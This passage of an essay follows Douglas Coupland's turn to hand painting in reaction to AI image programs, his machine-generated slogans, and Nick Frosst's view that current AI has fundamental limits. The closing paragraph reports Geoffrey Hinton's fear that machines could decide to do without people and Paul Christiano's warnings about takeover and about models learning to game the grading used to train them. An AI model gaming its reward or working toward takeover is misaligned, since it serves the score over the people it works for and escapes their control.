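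Coupland also discussed the book with the broadcaster Steve Paikin in December 2021, and with the CBC producer Lisa Christiansen at that year's Vancouver Writers Fest. In its short description of the talk, the festival says that the stories raise the question of how people should live, and doesn't mention AI.

### "I'm working against that"

After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, Coupland's tone changed, at least about pictures. From 25 October to 16 December 2023 he showed *The New Ice Age*, a set of iceberg paintings, at the Daniel Faria Gallery in Toronto, according to Art Viewer's *Douglas Coupland at Daniel Faria Gallery*. They were the first group of canvases he had painted entirely by hand. He discussed them in Bombardier's *A conversation with Douglas Coupland*, an undated interview the aircraft maker published after the show opened.

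The interviewer asked whether Coupland still thought of his life as an app, an idea from his 2021 Guardian essay, in which he had also called himself "a filter for words". "No. I'm off the app thing," he replied, then brought up AI unprompted. He said many young people were getting into a "neo-surrealism" that comes from AI programs, "and I'm working against that". Anyone who wants to see a duck eating spaghetti on top of Mount Everest, he said, can order the picture. Painting by hand was his way of bypassing this and finding out whether his skill and his central nervous system "deliver or don't deliver".

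Two years earlier he had named the Surrealists among the forerunners of his machine-made slogans. The duck on Everest puts everyday things side by side, much as they did. He probably objects that such pairings no longer take any effort. When a painter spent weeks on an absurd combination, a viewer could assume that it mattered to somebody, but a program can produce a thousand in a morning even if none of them matters to anyone.

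Bombardier's interview gives a more personal reason for the paintings than a change of mind about AI. His mother had died, and he realised that none of the work he had released had come directly from his brain through his hand and a brush. He was giving up cameras and machine fabrication as well as AI. He threw out the first six months of paintings, and he says he likes waiting for paint to dry because it forces him to overthink. His icebergs still borrow from the Group of Seven, the Canadian landscape painters of a century ago, so he can't be objecting to AI images merely because they reuse other people's art.

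The slogans are harder to exempt. Coupland made them by having a machine generate text and then choosing the parts he liked, which is roughly what the young neo-surrealists do with pictures. He could answer that the slogans model had learned from a million of his own words, while an image program learns from strangers' work. But that argument would defend only him, because he had a large body of work and a Google researcher to help him.

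His remedy is also personal. Painting by hand lets Coupland avoid competing with image programs because people want a Coupland, but it doesn't help an illustrator whose client just wants a picture of the duck. In this interview he doesn't discuss regulation, extinction, or illustrators and writers losing work, though he may well have done so elsewhere.

Frosst, who built the model Coupland used for the slogans, also keeps AI out of the work he wants to be difficult. He sings in a rock band, Good Kid, and when Maclean's asked whether AI had ever helped with his lyrics, he said it hadn't, because he wasn't trying to write faster. "I'm trying to do it slower," he said. "It's challenging. That's the point."

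### Two people who looked further

Coupland advised anxious people to look into AI a bit further. Frosst has worked on AI at Google and then at Cohere, which he co-founded, and he isn't frightened. He told Maclean's that in ten years the arrival of AI will look similar to that of the personal computer, and that much of the alarm comes from people trying to raise a lot of money. That may be true of some of them, but Cohere, which is worth US$7 billion and sells AI to banks, telephone companies and governments, also benefits when people are calm about AI.

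Frosst also has a technical reason, which Coupland never offered. He thinks that systems which generate each step from the steps before it have fundamental limitations and won't become as intelligent as people. This claim is more useful than "not a zombie apocalypse" because better systems could prove it wrong. Even if he is right, people could still misuse weaker systems. He accepts at least one limit on their use, saying Cohere follows the Canadian government's position that a machine should make no autonomous decision in a lethal setting.

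Others who have looked just as closely are worried. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who made Frosst his first hire at Google Brain, fears that machines could eventually decide to do without people. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has long warned publicly about an AI takeover. One of his concerns is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, so they may learn to game the grading. This wouldn't require an alien intelligence, because a system that is good at locating signals may locate the one that earns the score, even if it isn't the one its trainers had in mind.
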